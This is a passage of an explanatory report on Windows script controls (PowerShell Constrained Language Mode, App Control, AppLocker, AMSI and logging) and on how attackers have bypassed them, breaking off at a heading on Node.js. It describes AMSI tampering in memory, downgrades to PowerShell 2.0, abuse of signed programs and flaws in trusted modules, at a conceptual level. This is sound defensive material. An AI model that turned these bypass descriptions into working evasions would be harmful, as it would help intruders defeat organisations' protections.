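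Other vendors give similar instructions. Citrix's *PowerShell Constrained Language mode* (2026) explains that uberAgent, a monitoring product, collects some of its data through scripts, most of which need unrestricted PowerShell. A reply in *V4.0.5*, a discussion on PSAppDeployToolkit's forum, says that the toolkit, a set of scripts for installing software across an organisation, has "never supported constrained language mode and never will", and tells administrators to exempt the folder from which it runs. The user who had asked for help did so but still got an error, apparently because PowerShell could not dot-source a profile across language modes. The script ran once PowerShell started without the profile.

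A single line can make a script fail in Constrained Language Mode. Patch My PC investigated a script that checked whether Intune, Microsoft's device management service, had installed an application. The mode blocked a .NET method that the script used to decode some text. The log showed only that PowerShell did not recognise the term "l", which gave little hint of the cause. The organisation had turned on the mode through the environment variable. Patch My PC recommended removing the variable, signing the script and approving its publisher in AppLocker.

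Some failures have a workaround. Connect-VIServer, which connects PowerShell to VMware's server management software, fails with the error "Specified method is not supported". Broadcom's *Connect-VIServer cmdlet cannot be executed when PowerShell's LanguageMode is ConstrainedLanguage* advises adding an option to the command, saving the connection in a variable and naming that variable in every later command. This works, but existing scripts would need changes throughout.

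Ansible, a widely used tool for managing many machines at once, failed on Windows machines that enforced App Control until version 2.19 introduced experimental support. Ansible's *Windows App Control* warns that its module for sending commands to PowerShell runs all of them in Constrained Language Mode, where some will fail. Signed scripts can also fail signature checks, because any change to the text invalidates the signature, and one of Ansible's methods for reading a file removes the line breaks at the end by default.

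The mode can lead script writers to remove a safety feature. Many PowerShell commands have a -WhatIf option, which shows what a command would change without changing anything. Script writers support it by calling a method named ShouldProcess before each change, as Microsoft's *UseShouldProcessForStateChangingFunctions* recommends for functions that alter the system. In *Are there guidelines for building useful scripts in Constrained Language Mode?*, Stillion (2025), a Microsoft employee, reported that this call fails in Constrained Language Mode. This is presumably because ShouldProcess belongs to an object whose type is not on the approved list. Stillion could run the rest of each script only by deleting the call. The alternative is to get the script approved, which is reasonable for a permanent tool but slow for a script that an administrator has just written.

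### The burden of approval

Approval solves most of these problems, and an organisation can approve many scripts at once by trusting the certificate that signed them. But every approved module runs in Full Language Mode. If a module has a flaw that lets a user inject code or reach a private function, that user can run arbitrary code despite the policy. Microsoft therefore tells organisations to review each trusted module for vulnerabilities.

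This standard is demanding because a trusted module must withstand deliberate misuse, while an ordinary script only has to work when used as intended. The module's author has to consider every value a user could supply and every function the module exports. Few administrators who write scripts have experience with this kind of review, and an organisation may not be able to change a vendor's module even if it finds a flaw. Exempting a whole folder increases the risk, because every script in it becomes trusted. Citrix warns that ordinary users must not be able to write to such a folder.

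Guidance for script authors was slow to appear. Microsoft's 2017 article promised a companion piece on writing secure scripts, and over a year later a reader commented to ask whether it had come out. In 2025, Stillion was still asking for a guide to writing scripts for the mode. In March 2026, the PowerShell project added a rule to its script checker that finds incompatible code, based on a contribution described in joshcorr's *Add Optional PSUseConstrainedLanguageMode rule* (2026). The rule's documentation suggests fixes for common problems, such as using a cmdlet instead of a .NET type, but offers none for ShouldProcess.

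The rule is off by default because not all scripts need to be compatible with Constrained Language Mode. It also applies fewer checks to any script that appears to be signed. It looks only for the text that marks a signature and does not verify the signature itself, so a script with an invalid signature could pass the checker and then fail on a real machine. Script authors can set the rule to ignore signatures and apply every check.

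### Audit logging in PowerShell 7.4

The checker reads a script without running it, while the audit logging in PowerShell 7.4, released in November 2023, records problems as a script runs normally under an audit policy. Lee explains in *PowerShell 7.4 General Availability* (2023) that the logging is meant to show administrators which scripts they would have to modify before enforcing a policy.

A script might download a file through a .NET object, unpack it and copy the contents to a shared folder. An enforced policy would stop it at the download, so the administrator would learn nothing about the later steps. Under an audit policy, all three steps run, and the log may show that the unpacking step also calls .NET. The administrator can then decide whether to replace both steps with cmdlets or approve the script. Rewriting is often better when a cmdlet can do the same work, because nobody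 then has to review and approve the script as trusted code.

Microsoft's descriptions of this feature differ on which language mode audited scripts run in. Lee says Full Language Mode, while Microsoft's PowerShell security documentation says Constrained Language Mode without the errors. Either way, the script keeps working and the log records what would differ under enforcement.

The log has some gaps. A fix recorded on GitHub corrected four faults in the feature, including two method calls that the audit had missed even though they behave differently in real Constrained Language Mode. PowerShell can also report only on code that runs during the trial. A script that calls .NET once a year, when it closes the accounts, will probably look compatible after a month of auditing. The checker could find that line because it reads the whole file.

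The feature is also missing from Windows PowerShell 5.1, which comes with Windows and is the version many management tools start. An administrator could run the same scripts in PowerShell 7.4 to get more detail, but the two versions differ in other ways, so the scripts still need a final test in 5.1 on a few machines with an enforced policy.

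## What does the Antimalware Scan Interface see?

The Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI), which Microsoft introduced with Windows 10 in 2015, lets the installed antimalware product assess a script by its contents before it runs. Constrained Language Mode instead restricts any script that hasn't been approved, regardless of what the script does.

### The problem of disguised scripts

Microsoft's *Advances in scripting security and protection in Windows 10 and PowerShell v5* (2015) explains that scripts had always been difficult for antimalware engines because a script is so easy to obfuscate, or rewrite to hide its purpose. An engine could recover the original only by emulating the scripting language, which means working out what each line would produce.

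Microsoft's *How the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) helps you defend against malware* illustrates the contest between malware authors and scanner developers with a script that prints "pwnd!". A scanner can search files for the exact command. The malware author then splits the command into pieces, joins them when the script runs and passes the result to Invoke-Expression, which runs text as code. Scanner developers respond by emulating the join. The malware author switches to Base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits, and most engines learn to decode that too. The malware author then scrambles the text with XOR, a simple operation on its bits, which few engines can decode.

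Developers can still write signatures for the disguise itself. According to Microsoft, these make up the vast majority of signatures for script malware. But some malicious scripts, such as a short one that downloads a web page and runs part of it, resemble so many legitimate scripts that a signature would cause too many false alarms. Scanning files also fails when malicious code exists only in memory.

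PowerShell can only run ordinary PowerShell code, so even a script with many layers of obfuscation must eventually supply "plain, unobfuscated code", as Microsoft's Lee Holmes put it in a post quoted in TechRadar's *Windows 10 makes it easy for apps to banish malware*. AMSI lets the program running the script request a scan at that point.

### How a scan works

A scan involves a calling program, a Windows library named amsi.dll and a provider, the part of an antimalware product that examines the content. Microsoft's *Developer audience, and sample code* tells antimalware companies to supply the provider as a DLL and register it with Windows. Neither the caller nor the provider has to be written for the other, so any program can request a scan from any registered product.

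Astle and Graeber, in *Better know a data source*, describe the main calls. A complete scan goes as follows.

1. The caller loads amsi.dll and calls AmsiInitialize, which returns a handle for use in later calls.
2. It calls AmsiOpenSession if it wants to group several scans.
3. It passes the content to AmsiScanBuffer, with the content's length and a name for it, such as a filename or web address.
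4. The provider examines the content and returns a number as its verdict.
5. The caller uses AmsiResultIsMalware to interpret the number, then runs the content or refuses to.
6. When it has finished, it closes the session and shuts down its connection to AMSI.

Microsoft's *AMSI_RESULT enumeration (amsi.h)* defines the verdicts. Zero means the content is known to be good. One means the provider found nothing, but a future definition update might change that result. Any number from 32,768 upwards means malware. Providers can use lower numbers to estimate risk. Among these, numbers from 16,384 to 20,479 mean an administrator's policy has blocked the content.

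The calling application decides what to do about malicious content, unless the antimalware product has already acted by itself. AMSI therefore depends on the developers of each script host, just as App Control's script enforcement does.

A session helps when malicious code arrives in pieces. If a script generates five fragments and runs them one after another, each might look harmless. When the caller submits all five under the same session, the provider can consider them together, which Microsoft's *Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI)* says allows a better-informed decision than examining each fragment in isolation.

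Sessions are optional, however. In Astle and Graeber's recordings, PowerShell's submission has a session number, while those from .NET and Windows Management Instrumentation (WMI), a system for administering Windows machines, have a zero. This presumably means they belong to no session. A provider would then have to connect related scans in some other way, such as by checking whether they came from the same process.

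### A test string in two pieces

To let administrators test AMSI, Microsoft publishes a harmless string that Defender, its antimalware product, treats as malware. The string is "AMSI Test Sample:" followed by a long identifier. Microsoft also provides a two-line PowerShell test script. The first line joins two fragments to make the string, and the second passes it to Invoke-Expression.

The table compares AMSI with a simple file scanner that searches for the complete string.

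| Stage | What the file scanner can examine | What PowerShell submits through AMSI |
|---|---|---|
| The user saves the script | Two lines, with the string in fragments | Nothing |
| PowerShell loads the script | The same two lines | The same two lines |
| The first line joins the fragments | Nothing new, because the result is only in memory | Nothing |
| The second line passes the string to Invoke-Expression | Nothing new | The complete string |

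Defender recognises the string at the last stage. PowerShell then refuses to run it and reports an error that the script contains malicious content. By then, the first line has already run. Here it only joined some text, but a longer script could have deleted files before reaching the blocked line, and AMSI would not restore them.

Many real file scanners could join two fragments without AMSI. AMSI helps more against elaborate obfuscation, since PowerShell does all the decoding. In another demonstration, Microsoft typed an XOR-encoded script at the PowerShell prompt, so there was no file to scan. Defender still detected the test string with its standard signature.

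The test fails unless Defender's real-time protection, behaviour monitoring and script scanning are all on. It could also fail because of a misprint, since one digit of the identifier differs between Microsoft's script and the error message Microsoft tells readers to expect.

### Which programs call AMSI

Several Windows components and Microsoft server products call AMSI, but they submit different kinds of content.

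| Caller | What it submits |
|---|---|
| PowerShell | The text of scripts, typed commands and generated code |
| VBScript and JScript, including scripts run by wscript.exe and cscript.exe | Records of the operations that a script performs |
| Office macros | Records of the operations that a macro performs |
| .NET Framework 4.8 and later | Complete compiled libraries that a program loads from memory |
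| WMI | Records of management operations |
| User Account Control, which asks users to approve administrator rights | Details of programs and installers that request those rights |
| Volume Shadow Copy Service, which keeps earlier copies of files | Requests to delete or resize those copies |
| Exchange Server and SharePoint Server | Web requests from other machines |

While an Office macro runs, Office logs its calls to Windows functions and COM objects, along with the data it passes to them. When the macro makes a high-risk call, Office pauses the macro and submits the log to the antimalware provider through AMSI. If the provider finds malicious behaviour, Office closes the session. The provider doesn't have to untangle the macro's source code because the log shows what the macro was trying to do.

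This method depends on which calls Office treats as high-risk, and a script that avoids them might never reach the provider. *Defensive Technology*, a post on text/plain, the blog of Eric Lawrence, who works on Microsoft Defender, explains that developers have to choose such triggers carefully to balance security against speed. Web browsers do not submit JavaScript from web pages, because it already runs in a sandbox and scanning would slow it down.

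Microsoft has gradually made more of its software submit content to AMSI. Exchange Server has submitted web requests since its June 2021 updates, according to Microsoft (2021). Microsoft's *Configure AMSI integration* describes a 2025 version of SharePoint Server that can also submit the body of a request, where an attacker might put harmful content. In June 2026, text/plain's *Participatory Extensible Security* (2026) reported that test versions of Windows were submitting text that users pasted from the internet into the Run dialog. This is meant to stop ClickFix attacks, which trick people into running malicious commands themselves.

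An application that newly calls AMSI works with existing antimalware products, but they may not be able to judge the content it submits. The scan call has no separate field for the type of content. A product that looks for malicious machine code, for example, will find little of use in a typed command. Lawrence wants a richer interface that gives the antimalware product more context. Microsoft states in its Defender documentation that AMSI does not currently support Python or Perl.

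### .NET calls in PowerShell 7.3

The text of a script does not always show what the script will do. A line might call a .NET method to download a file from an address held in a variable. A provider that receives only the text gets the variable's name, but the script may not compute the address until it runs.

According to Microsoft's *What's New in PowerShell 7.3*, that version also sends AMSI all calls to .NET methods, a feature that was previously experimental. The provider can therefore inspect the address the script passed to the download method, even if the script assembled it from fragments.

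Some script authors objected because method arguments can include passwords and other secrets. In a GitHub discussion, one participant complained that PowerShell was submitting all text passed to every .NET method, and asked how to protect that data. Another replied that antimalware software can usually read the computer's memory anyway, so anyone who does not trust it with the data should not install it. Even so, a product may also store what it receives or send it elsewhere, which would leave more copies of a password to protect.

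### Approval compared with detection

Application control checks whether a script is approved, while AMSI checks for signs that it is malicious. An unfamiliar but harmless script will therefore run normally under AMSI but may fail under application control. New malware may also run normally under AMSI if the provider does not recognise it.

Astle and Graeber showed that an AMSI provider can receive all the relevant code without raising an alarm. They used a script that delivers the ZLoader malware, which compiles a small .NET library in memory and uses it to run machine code hidden in the script's text. AMSI received both the PowerShell code and the compiled library, but the verdict for each was "not detected". This was not a fair test of the antimalware product, because they had replaced the harmful machine code with instructions that do nothing.

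Constrained Language Mode would have stopped this script when it tried to create the .NET compiler, which is not an approved type. It would have done so even if no one had seen the malware before. Microsoft recommends application control in its Defender documentation because Constrained Language Mode essentially prevents PowerShell scripts from loading malicious libraries directly into memory.

Application control does not look for harmful behaviour in code that the policy approves. If an attacker signs a malicious script with a company's stolen certificate, the policy may let it run in Full Language Mode. PowerShell still submits approved scripts to AMSI, so the antimalware provider may recognise the attack.

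Constrained Language Mode and AMSI are not much help when the harm depends on who runs a script and why. A command that copies a confidential file looks the same in a nightly backup as in a theft. Constrained Language Mode allows the command, and there is little in it for an antimalware provider to flag as malicious.

### When no provider responds

Unlike application control, AMSI usually lets code run by default, because the calling program continues unless it receives a verdict to block the code. Microsoft says that AmsiScanBuffer returns an error code if the scan fails. The calling program's developers have to decide how to handle that error.

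SharePoint regularly checks that its scans are working. Microsoft's *Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) protection may not be working (SharePoint Server)* describes the warning that administrators receive if the scanning engine does not respond as expected. According to the warning, web applications may be unprotected, which suggests that SharePoint continues to serve them. One possible cause is that the antimalware product's real-time protection is turned off.

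PowerShell can also run without AMSI. *github PowerShell/PowerShell v7.3.4* (2023), a copy of that version's release notes, lists a fix for Nano Server, a very small edition of Windows that does not include AMSI. A working PowerShell session is therefore no evidence that a product is scanning its scripts.

Certain protected processes can load only DLLs with particular signatures. If an installed AMSI provider lacks the right signature, Windows skips it and records an error in the event log. Microsoft explains how to filter out these errors, since companies cannot sign their AMSI providers for such processes and the errors have no practical use.

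### Scanning from inside the process

The antimalware provider's DLL runs inside the program that requests the scan, so when PowerShell submits a script, the provider's code shares PowerShell's memory. This saves time because Windows does not have to start another process or copy the content to it.

It also means that a fault in the provider can crash every program that uses AMSI. The user may see several unrelated programs fail without learning that the failures have a common cause. A slow provider can also delay all these programs, and a machine may have more than one provider. Lawrence hopes that a future interface will keep other companies' code out of the calling program, and that Microsoft will eventually move AMSI's functions into the Windows Endpoint Security Platform, which is still in development.

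The arrangement also weakens AMSI as a defence, because malicious code that gets past the scan runs in the same process as the scanning code and may be able to tamper with it. Microsoft's *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (2024) states that AMSI "is not a security boundary" and that it assumes nobody has already compromised the process. AMSI is meant to make it harder for malicious code to get in.

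User Account Control is an exception. Its scans run in a separate, protected process, and only companies in Microsoft's antivirus partnership programme can supply providers for them. This is safer, but it excludes smaller developers who could write a provider for PowerShell.

### Script block logging

AMSI is mainly useful while a script is running. To find out later what ran, investigators can use script block logging, which Microsoft introduced with PowerShell 5 and added to PowerShell 4 through an update. A script block is PowerShell's basic unit of code, such as a typed command or the body of a function. When an administrator turns on this logging, PowerShell writes an event 4104 containing the text of every script block it processes.

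The log includes code that a script generates while running. Microsoft's *PowerShell ♥ the Blue Team* (2015) demonstrates this with a script that decodes a scrambled command and passes it to Invoke-Expression. PowerShell writes four entries: the decoding function, the line that calls it, the line with Invoke-Expression and the decoded command, which prints "Pwnd". An investigator can therefore read the command without decoding it.

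Event 4104 also supplements App Control's event 8029, because it can show the commands in a script that ran despite failing the policy. It does not show whether the commands succeeded, so Microsoft also offers transcription, which records a session's commands and their output.

PowerShell normally records a script block only the first time a session uses it. Administrators can also log each time a block starts and finishes, as events 4105 and 4106, but Microsoft warns that this can produce an enormous number of entries. Even with full logging off, PowerShell records blocks that contain code common in malicious scripts, unless an administrator has explicitly disabled the feature. Microsoft calls this automatic logging a last resort, for companies that realise only after an attack that they need a log.

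An attacker who reads the log can find passwords, because scripts sometimes contain them. Microsoft's *about_Logging_Windows* recommends Protected Event Logging, which encrypts the entries with a public key. Reading them requires the matching private key, which administrators should keep on another machine. An attacker might also flood the log with meaningless entries until the earlier ones disappear, so Microsoft advises copying events to another computer as soon as possible.

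PowerShell 7 has its own log and logging settings, separate from those of Windows PowerShell 5.1. An administrator must also run a setup script before version 7 can write to the Windows event log. An organisation that configures logging only for version 5.1 could therefore have no record of scripts that an intruder runs in version 7.

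## How have attackers got round these controls, and how well have they held?

Attackers and security researchers have found ways round AMSI, Constrained Language Mode and application control. Microsoft has fixed many of these bypasses one at a time, but most of the weaknesses behind them remain. The controls still stop some attacks and make others slower and easier to detect.

A bypass usually exploits an assumption in the control's design, such as that an approved program will run only approved code. Microsoft can often block one method without making the assumption any safer to rely on.

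### Tampering with AMSI from inside

Most known attacks on AMSI break its assumption that nobody has compromised the process that requests the scan.

In May 2016, Matt Graeber published a single line of PowerShell that switched off AMSI for the current session. The line changed an internal value that records whether AMSI has failed to start, and PowerShell then stopped requesting scans (Gallagher, *AMSI bypasses remain tricks of the malware trade*, Sophos).

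Antimalware companies began to treat the line that disabled AMSI as malicious. PowerShell submits a script for scanning before running it, so a scanner can catch an attempt to disable AMSI while AMSI still works. This detection covered only known versions of one technique. Attackers responded by obfuscating the line, and Gallagher was still finding disguised versions five years later.

In another bypass from 2016, Cornelis de Plaa got PowerShell to load a counterfeit AMSI library that did nothing. Microsoft responded by changing PowerShell so that it crashes if the library lacks the functions it needs. An attacker can still use the method by writing a counterfeit that includes those functions, but this takes more work.

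By 2021, most attempts involved overwriting part of the genuine library after PowerShell had loaded it, so that scans failed and PowerShell let the script through. Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for simulating attacks, offers this technique. Gallagher also found it in a downloader for Agent Tesla, which gives attackers remote access to a machine, and in WannaMine, which uses infected machines to mine cryptocurrency.

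Antimalware products block many of these attempts, but such attacks will probably remain possible for as long as the scanning code runs in the same process as the script it scans. Constrained Language Mode offers some protection because it blocks the .NET features that the known PowerShell methods for changing the library or the internal value depend on. An unapproved script should therefore be unable to use those methods on a machine with an enforced policy, which makes AMSI more dependable when application control is also in place.

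### Going back to PowerShell 2.0

Attackers can avoid a control added in an update by using an older version of the interpreter that the update left on the machine. Windows PowerShell 2.0, which first came with Windows 7, has neither AMSI scanning nor the later logging. Microsoft kept it as an optional feature in newer versions of Windows because some old software needed it. Where it was still installed, anyone who could start PowerShell could run a script in version 2.0 without those controls. Gallagher lists this among the ways attackers avoid AMSI.

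Microsoft declared PowerShell 2.0 obsolete in 2017 but did not remove it until 2025. According to Microsoft's *PowerShell 2.0 removal from Windows* (2025), test versions of Windows lost it in July, Windows 11 24H2 in August and Windows Server 2025 in September. The August change came in a non-security update and the September one in a security update, according to a copy of Microsoft's customer notice published by itelio. All later versions of both systems also leave it out.

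If a script or scheduled task specifies PowerShell 2.0 on one of these systems, Windows starts version 5.1 instead. Microsoft says most old scripts still work. An attacker who specifies version 2.0 also gets 5.1, which supports AMSI and Constrained Language Mode.

The removal closes this route on up-to-date systems, which makes it Microsoft's most complete remedy for any of these bypasses. It does not cover Windows 10 or older editions of Windows Server, where administrators have to check for the feature and remove it themselves. Microsoft also offers a download that restores version 2.0 as a temporary last resort. Ordinary users cannot install it because it requires administrator rights. However, an organisation that restores version 2.0 for one old program also restores the bypass.

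Attackers can also evade AMSI by using an interpreter that has never supported it. Gallagher describes intruders who brought their own copy of Node.js or used programs compiled from Python. In an extreme case, the Ragnar Locker ransomware gang installed an entire virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and ran its malware there, where the scanner could not inspect it.

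Removing PowerShell 2.0 does not stop these methods. An enforced application control policy can block an interpreter that the attacker brings along, because it is an unapproved program. But if the organisation has already approved Python for its own work, the attacker can use that copy.

### Approved programs that run unapproved code

Many policies approve every program that Microsoft has signed. This is convenient, but a signature only shows who published a program and that nobody has altered it, not that the program is safe to allow. Some signed programs can run code that a user supplies, so an attacker can use them to run code the policy would otherwise block.

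A Microsoft employee's summary of programs that attackers can use to get round application control names powershell.exe, wscript.exe and msbuild.exe, a tool developers use to build programs from source code. It also names older versions of BGInfo, a utility that displays information about a computer on its desktop background.

Microsoft's main remedy is a list of programs it recommends blocking, compiled with help from outside security researchers. Administrators add the list to their policy as deny rules, which App Control checks before its allow rules. A policy can then allow Microsoft's software in general but still block the listed programs. BornCity's *Windows Defender Application Control* (2022) notes that Microsoft makes an exception for any program an organisation specifically needs.

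Governments have taken up the recommendation. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Microsoft recommended block rules* (2019) encouraged administrators to test the rules and apply them to programs they were not using. According to Microsoft, Australia's Essential Eight requires the rules at the top two of its three maturity levels.

The current version of BGInfo no longer has the weakness, so administrators only have to block older versions. The same fix would not work for msbuild.exe, because its purpose is to carry out instructions from a developer's files. A company that writes software may have to allow msbuild.exe on some machines and accept the risk there.

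Like antivirus software, the block list covers only what someone has already discovered. An organisation that approves everything from a large publisher will probably approve some programs whose dangers nobody has noticed yet. It can reduce this risk by approving only the specific programs it needs, though this means more work when they change. It also has to keep its copy of the list current, since Microsoft updates the published version regularly.

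Even a complete list can contain mistakes. Varonis' *Copy-Paste Pitfalls* (2025) found that many of the rules blocked a program only up to version 65355, apparently a misprint for 65535, the highest number the field can hold. Such a rule would not block a program with a version number above 65355.

An attacker would have to alter a program to give it such a high number, and that would break its signature. A policy that allows only signed programs would still block the altered copy, and Varonis did not consider the error critical. Microsoft corrected the published list, but this did not change the policies of organisations that had already copied the rules.

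### Flaws in trusted PowerShell code

Because approved modules run in Full Language Mode, a flaw in one of them can let a restricted user run arbitrary code. The ScheduledJob module had such a flaw in the way it loaded saved jobs. Microsoft signed the module and shipped it with Windows, so most policies trusted it. An attacker could presumably have used a maliciously crafted saved job to run code with the same trust as the module.

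The flaw is listed as CVE-2018-0958 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. OpenCVE's *CVE-2018-0958* (2018), first published on 9 May 2018, describes it as a way to bypass Device Guard on Windows 10 and Windows Server 2016. Eight days later, Microsoft announced that PowerShell would disable the whole module when running in Constrained Language Mode under an application control policy.

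That closed the route through ScheduledJob but took away a feature some administrators used. Other flaws in trusted code followed. Tenable's *CVE-2018-8215* describes one that let an attacker inject malicious code into a PowerShell session, and distinguishes it from six others apparently of the same kind.

FortiGuard's *Microsoft Device Guard Code Integrity Policy CVE-2018-8492 Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* describes another case from 2018. An attacker with access to the machine could inject code into a script that the policy trusted, and the code would run with the same trust. Microsoft's update changed how PowerShell exposes functions, which suggests a broader fix than disabling one module. However, a flaw listed in 2020, CVE-2020-0951, again let an attacker use PowerShell to run commands that App Control should have blocked.

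PowerShell's own restrictions have also had gaps. According to Microsoft, a No Language session on a locked-down machine could still use Add-Type before version 7.2. Constrained Language Mode already restricted that cmdlet, even though it is the less strict of the two modes.

Microsoft can fix each of these flaws once someone reports it, but it cannot guarantee that the next approved module will be safe. PowerShell's rules on dot-sourcing and wildcard exports prevent some common mistakes, but they do not help when a deliberately exported function mishandles its input. The risk grows with every module an organisation approves, including those it writes itself.

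### Settings mistaken for enforcement

Some organisations believe they have restricted PowerShell when they have only changed a setting that a user can get round. For example, the company whose script Patch My PC investigated relied on the `__PSLockdownPolicy` environment variable.

Even if ordinary users can't change the machine-wide variable, they might still escape the restriction on a machine that relies only on that variable. Microsoft explains that PowerShell has a testing feature that gives a script Full Language Mode if its filename follows a certain pattern.

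An enforced Device Guard policy blocks both routes because neither testing feature can override it. Administrators may still rely on the variable, even if Microsoft's documentation makes the distinction clear.

AppLocker could give a similar false impression because of PowerShell's execution policy, a setting that controls when PowerShell runs script files. Users can override this policy when they start PowerShell. The override could also defeat AppLocker's rules if they only denied particular scripts and PowerShell was not in Constrained Language Mode. Microsoft fixed this in PowerShell 7.2 by making AppLocker's rules take precedence over the execution policy.

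The opposite mistake is to install a real policy but leave script enforcement off. Microsoft says the Essential Eight's rule on restricting scripts requires script enforcement, so an auditor needs to check that enforcement is on as well as that a policy is installed.

### The Windows 11 24H2 fault

The AppLocker failure in Windows 11 24H2 was a regression caused by an update, not by an attacker. PowerShell began accepting the result of a new policy check without also checking AppLocker, so script files ran in Full Language Mode even though typed commands were still restricted.

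Neowin's *Admins find Windows 11 24H2 PowerShell AppLocker/WDAC script enforcement broken for months* traces the first report to a Stack Exchange user, CFou, whose PowerShell was running in Full Language Mode when it should have been restricted. Another user reproduced the fault on Windows 11 24H2, and a third raised it on a Reddit forum for system administrators. Patch My PC then showed that the same default AppLocker rules still worked on the previous version, Windows 11 23H2.

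That comparison used Windows PowerShell 5.1. According to an answer in *powershell constrained language mode doesnt work within scripts*, a copy of a forum discussion, the fault also affected PowerShell 7.4 on Windows 11 23H2, so some organisations may have been exposed before they installed 24H2.

Microsoft's 13 May 2025 update appears to have fixed the fault in Windows PowerShell. Patch My PC saw the restrictions working again on Windows build 26100.4061, the build number that Microsoft's *May 13, 2025—KB5058411 (OS Build 26100.4061)* (2025) gives for the update. The forum answer also credits this update, and adds that PowerShell 7.4.10 contains the separate fix for PowerShell 7, so organisations did not have to wait for version 7.6.

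According to Patch My PC, Microsoft fixed the fault in WLDP and left PowerShell largely unchanged. When the fix is active, PowerShell checks each script individually instead of relying on temporary test files to detect AppLocker. This removes an awkward workaround as well as the fault, but a later change to PowerShell or WLDP could introduce a new fault.

The fault lasted several months on machines that got Windows 11 24H2 early. During that time, an attacker could escape Constrained Language Mode just by running an ordinary script. Patch My PC reports no attacks that exploited it.

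Reviewing the AppLocker rules would not have revealed the problem, because the rules were correct. The Essential Eight's top two levels require organisations to validate their rules at least once a year, but an annual check could have missed the whole episode. A better test would be to run a harmless, unapproved script from a file after each Windows update and check whether PowerShell restricts it.

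### What Microsoft undertakes to fix

Whether Microsoft fixes a bypass promptly depends partly on how it classifies the control. It normally issues a security update if a flaw is serious enough and defeats the purpose of a recognised security boundary or security feature. A security boundary, such as the one between two processes' memory, separates code and data with different levels of trust. Microsoft also classifies some features as "defense-in-depth", meaning that they add protection but may have limitations by design.

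| Control | Classification | What Microsoft normally does about a bypass |
|---|---|---|
| App Control | Security feature | Fixes it if it is serious enough, unless it uses a program that the policy permits or requires administrator rights |
| AppLocker | Defence in depth | Considers it for a later version of Windows, without a security update |
| AMSI | Not listed, and Microsoft says elsewhere that it is not a security boundary | Makes no general commitment |
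| Constrained Language Mode | Not listed separately | May treat it as a bypass of App Control if a policy is in force |

Microsoft fixes flaws in App Control itself, as it has undertaken to do. Rapid7's *Microsoft Windows* (2025) describes a bypass caused by faulty access control, for which Microsoft released updates in April 2025. Another Rapid7 entry describes a failure to check digital signatures properly, which Microsoft fixed in June 2025.

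The exception for permitted programs covers most of the programs on the recommended block list, which is why Microsoft tells administrators to block them. It also covers an approved copy of Python that runs an unapproved script. Microsoft's stated goal for App Control includes only scripts run by "enlightened Windows script hosts", and ordinary Python is not one.

The exception for administrators is harder to reconcile with Microsoft's 2017 advice to use system-wide policies as protection against malicious administrators. Under the company's servicing criteria, administrators control the security of a device and can disable its security features. An App Control policy may still slow down an intruder who has an administrator's password, but Microsoft does not promise to fix every way round it.

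Microsoft sometimes goes further than the criteria require. NVD's *CVE-2020-0951 Detail* states that an attacker needed administrator access to exploit that flaw in App Control. The current criteria would exclude it, yet it is officially listed as a security vulnerability. The criteria allow such exceptions, and the May 2025 AppLocker fix may be another.

Microsoft would also treat it as a vulnerability if Windows let an unauthorised process tamper with another process's memory. That policy does not cover the usual AMSI bypasses, in which a script changes only the PowerShell process it is already running in.

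### What the attack figures measure

Over 98% of the attempts to bypass AMSI in Sophos's data involved tampering with the AMSI library in memory, according to Gallagher. Graeber's 2016 method and its variants made up about 1%. Gallagher says the 1% figure covers 90 days from February to May 2021, and the 98% figure presumably covers the same period. The data came from machines that Sophos protected, but Gallagher does not give the number of machines or attempts.

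The figure shows which method was most common among the attempts Sophos detected. It does not show how often the method worked, because Sophos could not count attempts it missed. It also does not mean that 98% of attackers chose this method, since one attacker or piece of malware can make many attempts.

The WannaMine case shows how large this effect could be. The malware had infected one unprotected machine on a customer's network and kept trying to spread to the protected ones. Sophos blocked every attempt, but at the peak it recorded more than 300 a day on each machine that reported AMSI data. If ten machines had reported at that rate, a single infection would have added over 3,000 attempts a day to the total.

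Some of the recorded attempts may have been the work of penetration testers, whom companies hire to look for weaknesses. Most of the attempts that used Graeber's method came from addresses inside the organisation's network, and Gallagher thinks these were made by either penetration testers or intruders moving between machines. The data did not always show which.

The figures are also too old to show how attackers responded to later changes, such as the removal of PowerShell 2.0. Gallagher reports that some attackers had already turned to Node.js and Python by 2021, but does not say how many. AMSI data is a poor measure of such a shift, since neither interpreter submits its scripts for scanning. If attackers moved from PowerShell to Python, AMSI detections could fall while the number of attacks stayed the same.

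Newer statistics on PowerShell abuse, including any from 2025 or 2026, would have similar problems. A rise might mean attackers were using PowerShell more, or that more organisations had turned on its logging. A count of incidents is also of little use for judging Constrained Language Mode unless it records whether each machine had an enforced policy. The most useful evidence would be a comparison of similar organisations with and without these controls that also counted intrusions through other interpreters.

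### Why defenders still use them

Defenders argue that a control can be worth having even if a skilled attacker can get round it. The attacker has to find a bypass that works on the target's version of Windows, disguise it from the antimalware product and run it before the main attack. Each step takes effort and gives the defender a chance to detect the attack.

Gallagher describes an intrusion that shows the extra work involved. The attacker wanted to run a malicious PowerShell script that Defender normally recognises and blocks. To get it past the scan, the attacker first ran a version of Graeber's bypass, compressed and encoded to avoid detection. But antimalware products could also detect the bypass script, and Sophos did.

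AMSI also helps investigators even when it does not stop an attack. A network log might show that PowerShell contacted a suspicious website but not what it downloaded or ran. Astle and Graeber say AMSI data can help answer that question, because it includes the submitted code even if the code was never saved as a file. Before AMSI, some security companies got similar information by inserting their own code into other programs, which could make those programs unstable.

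Graeber, who co-wrote that assessment, also published the one-line bypass in 2016. He and Astle still call AMSI one of the most significant improvements in what security products can observe.

These benefits depend on someone collecting and reading the records. The Essential Eight's upper two levels require organisations to log allowed and blocked events centrally and to protect the logs from alteration. If an attacker disables AMSI in a PowerShell session, scanning stops for that session, so the most useful record may be of the attempt to disable it.

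When an application control policy is also in force, an attacker who wants to run unrestricted code must find a flaw in trusted code, a dangerous approved program or a mistake in the policy. If the policy approves Python, the attacker can use it to run that code without searching further.

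## Can Python and Node.js be brought under the same kind of control?

Python and Node.js could both check scripts against an App Control policy, but their standard releases don't. A Microsoft engineer has proposed adding the check to Node.js, but the project has not accepted the change. Python has had hooks for such a check since version 3.8, but an organisation that wants one has to write it and build its own copy of Python that includes it.

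### The Node.js proposal

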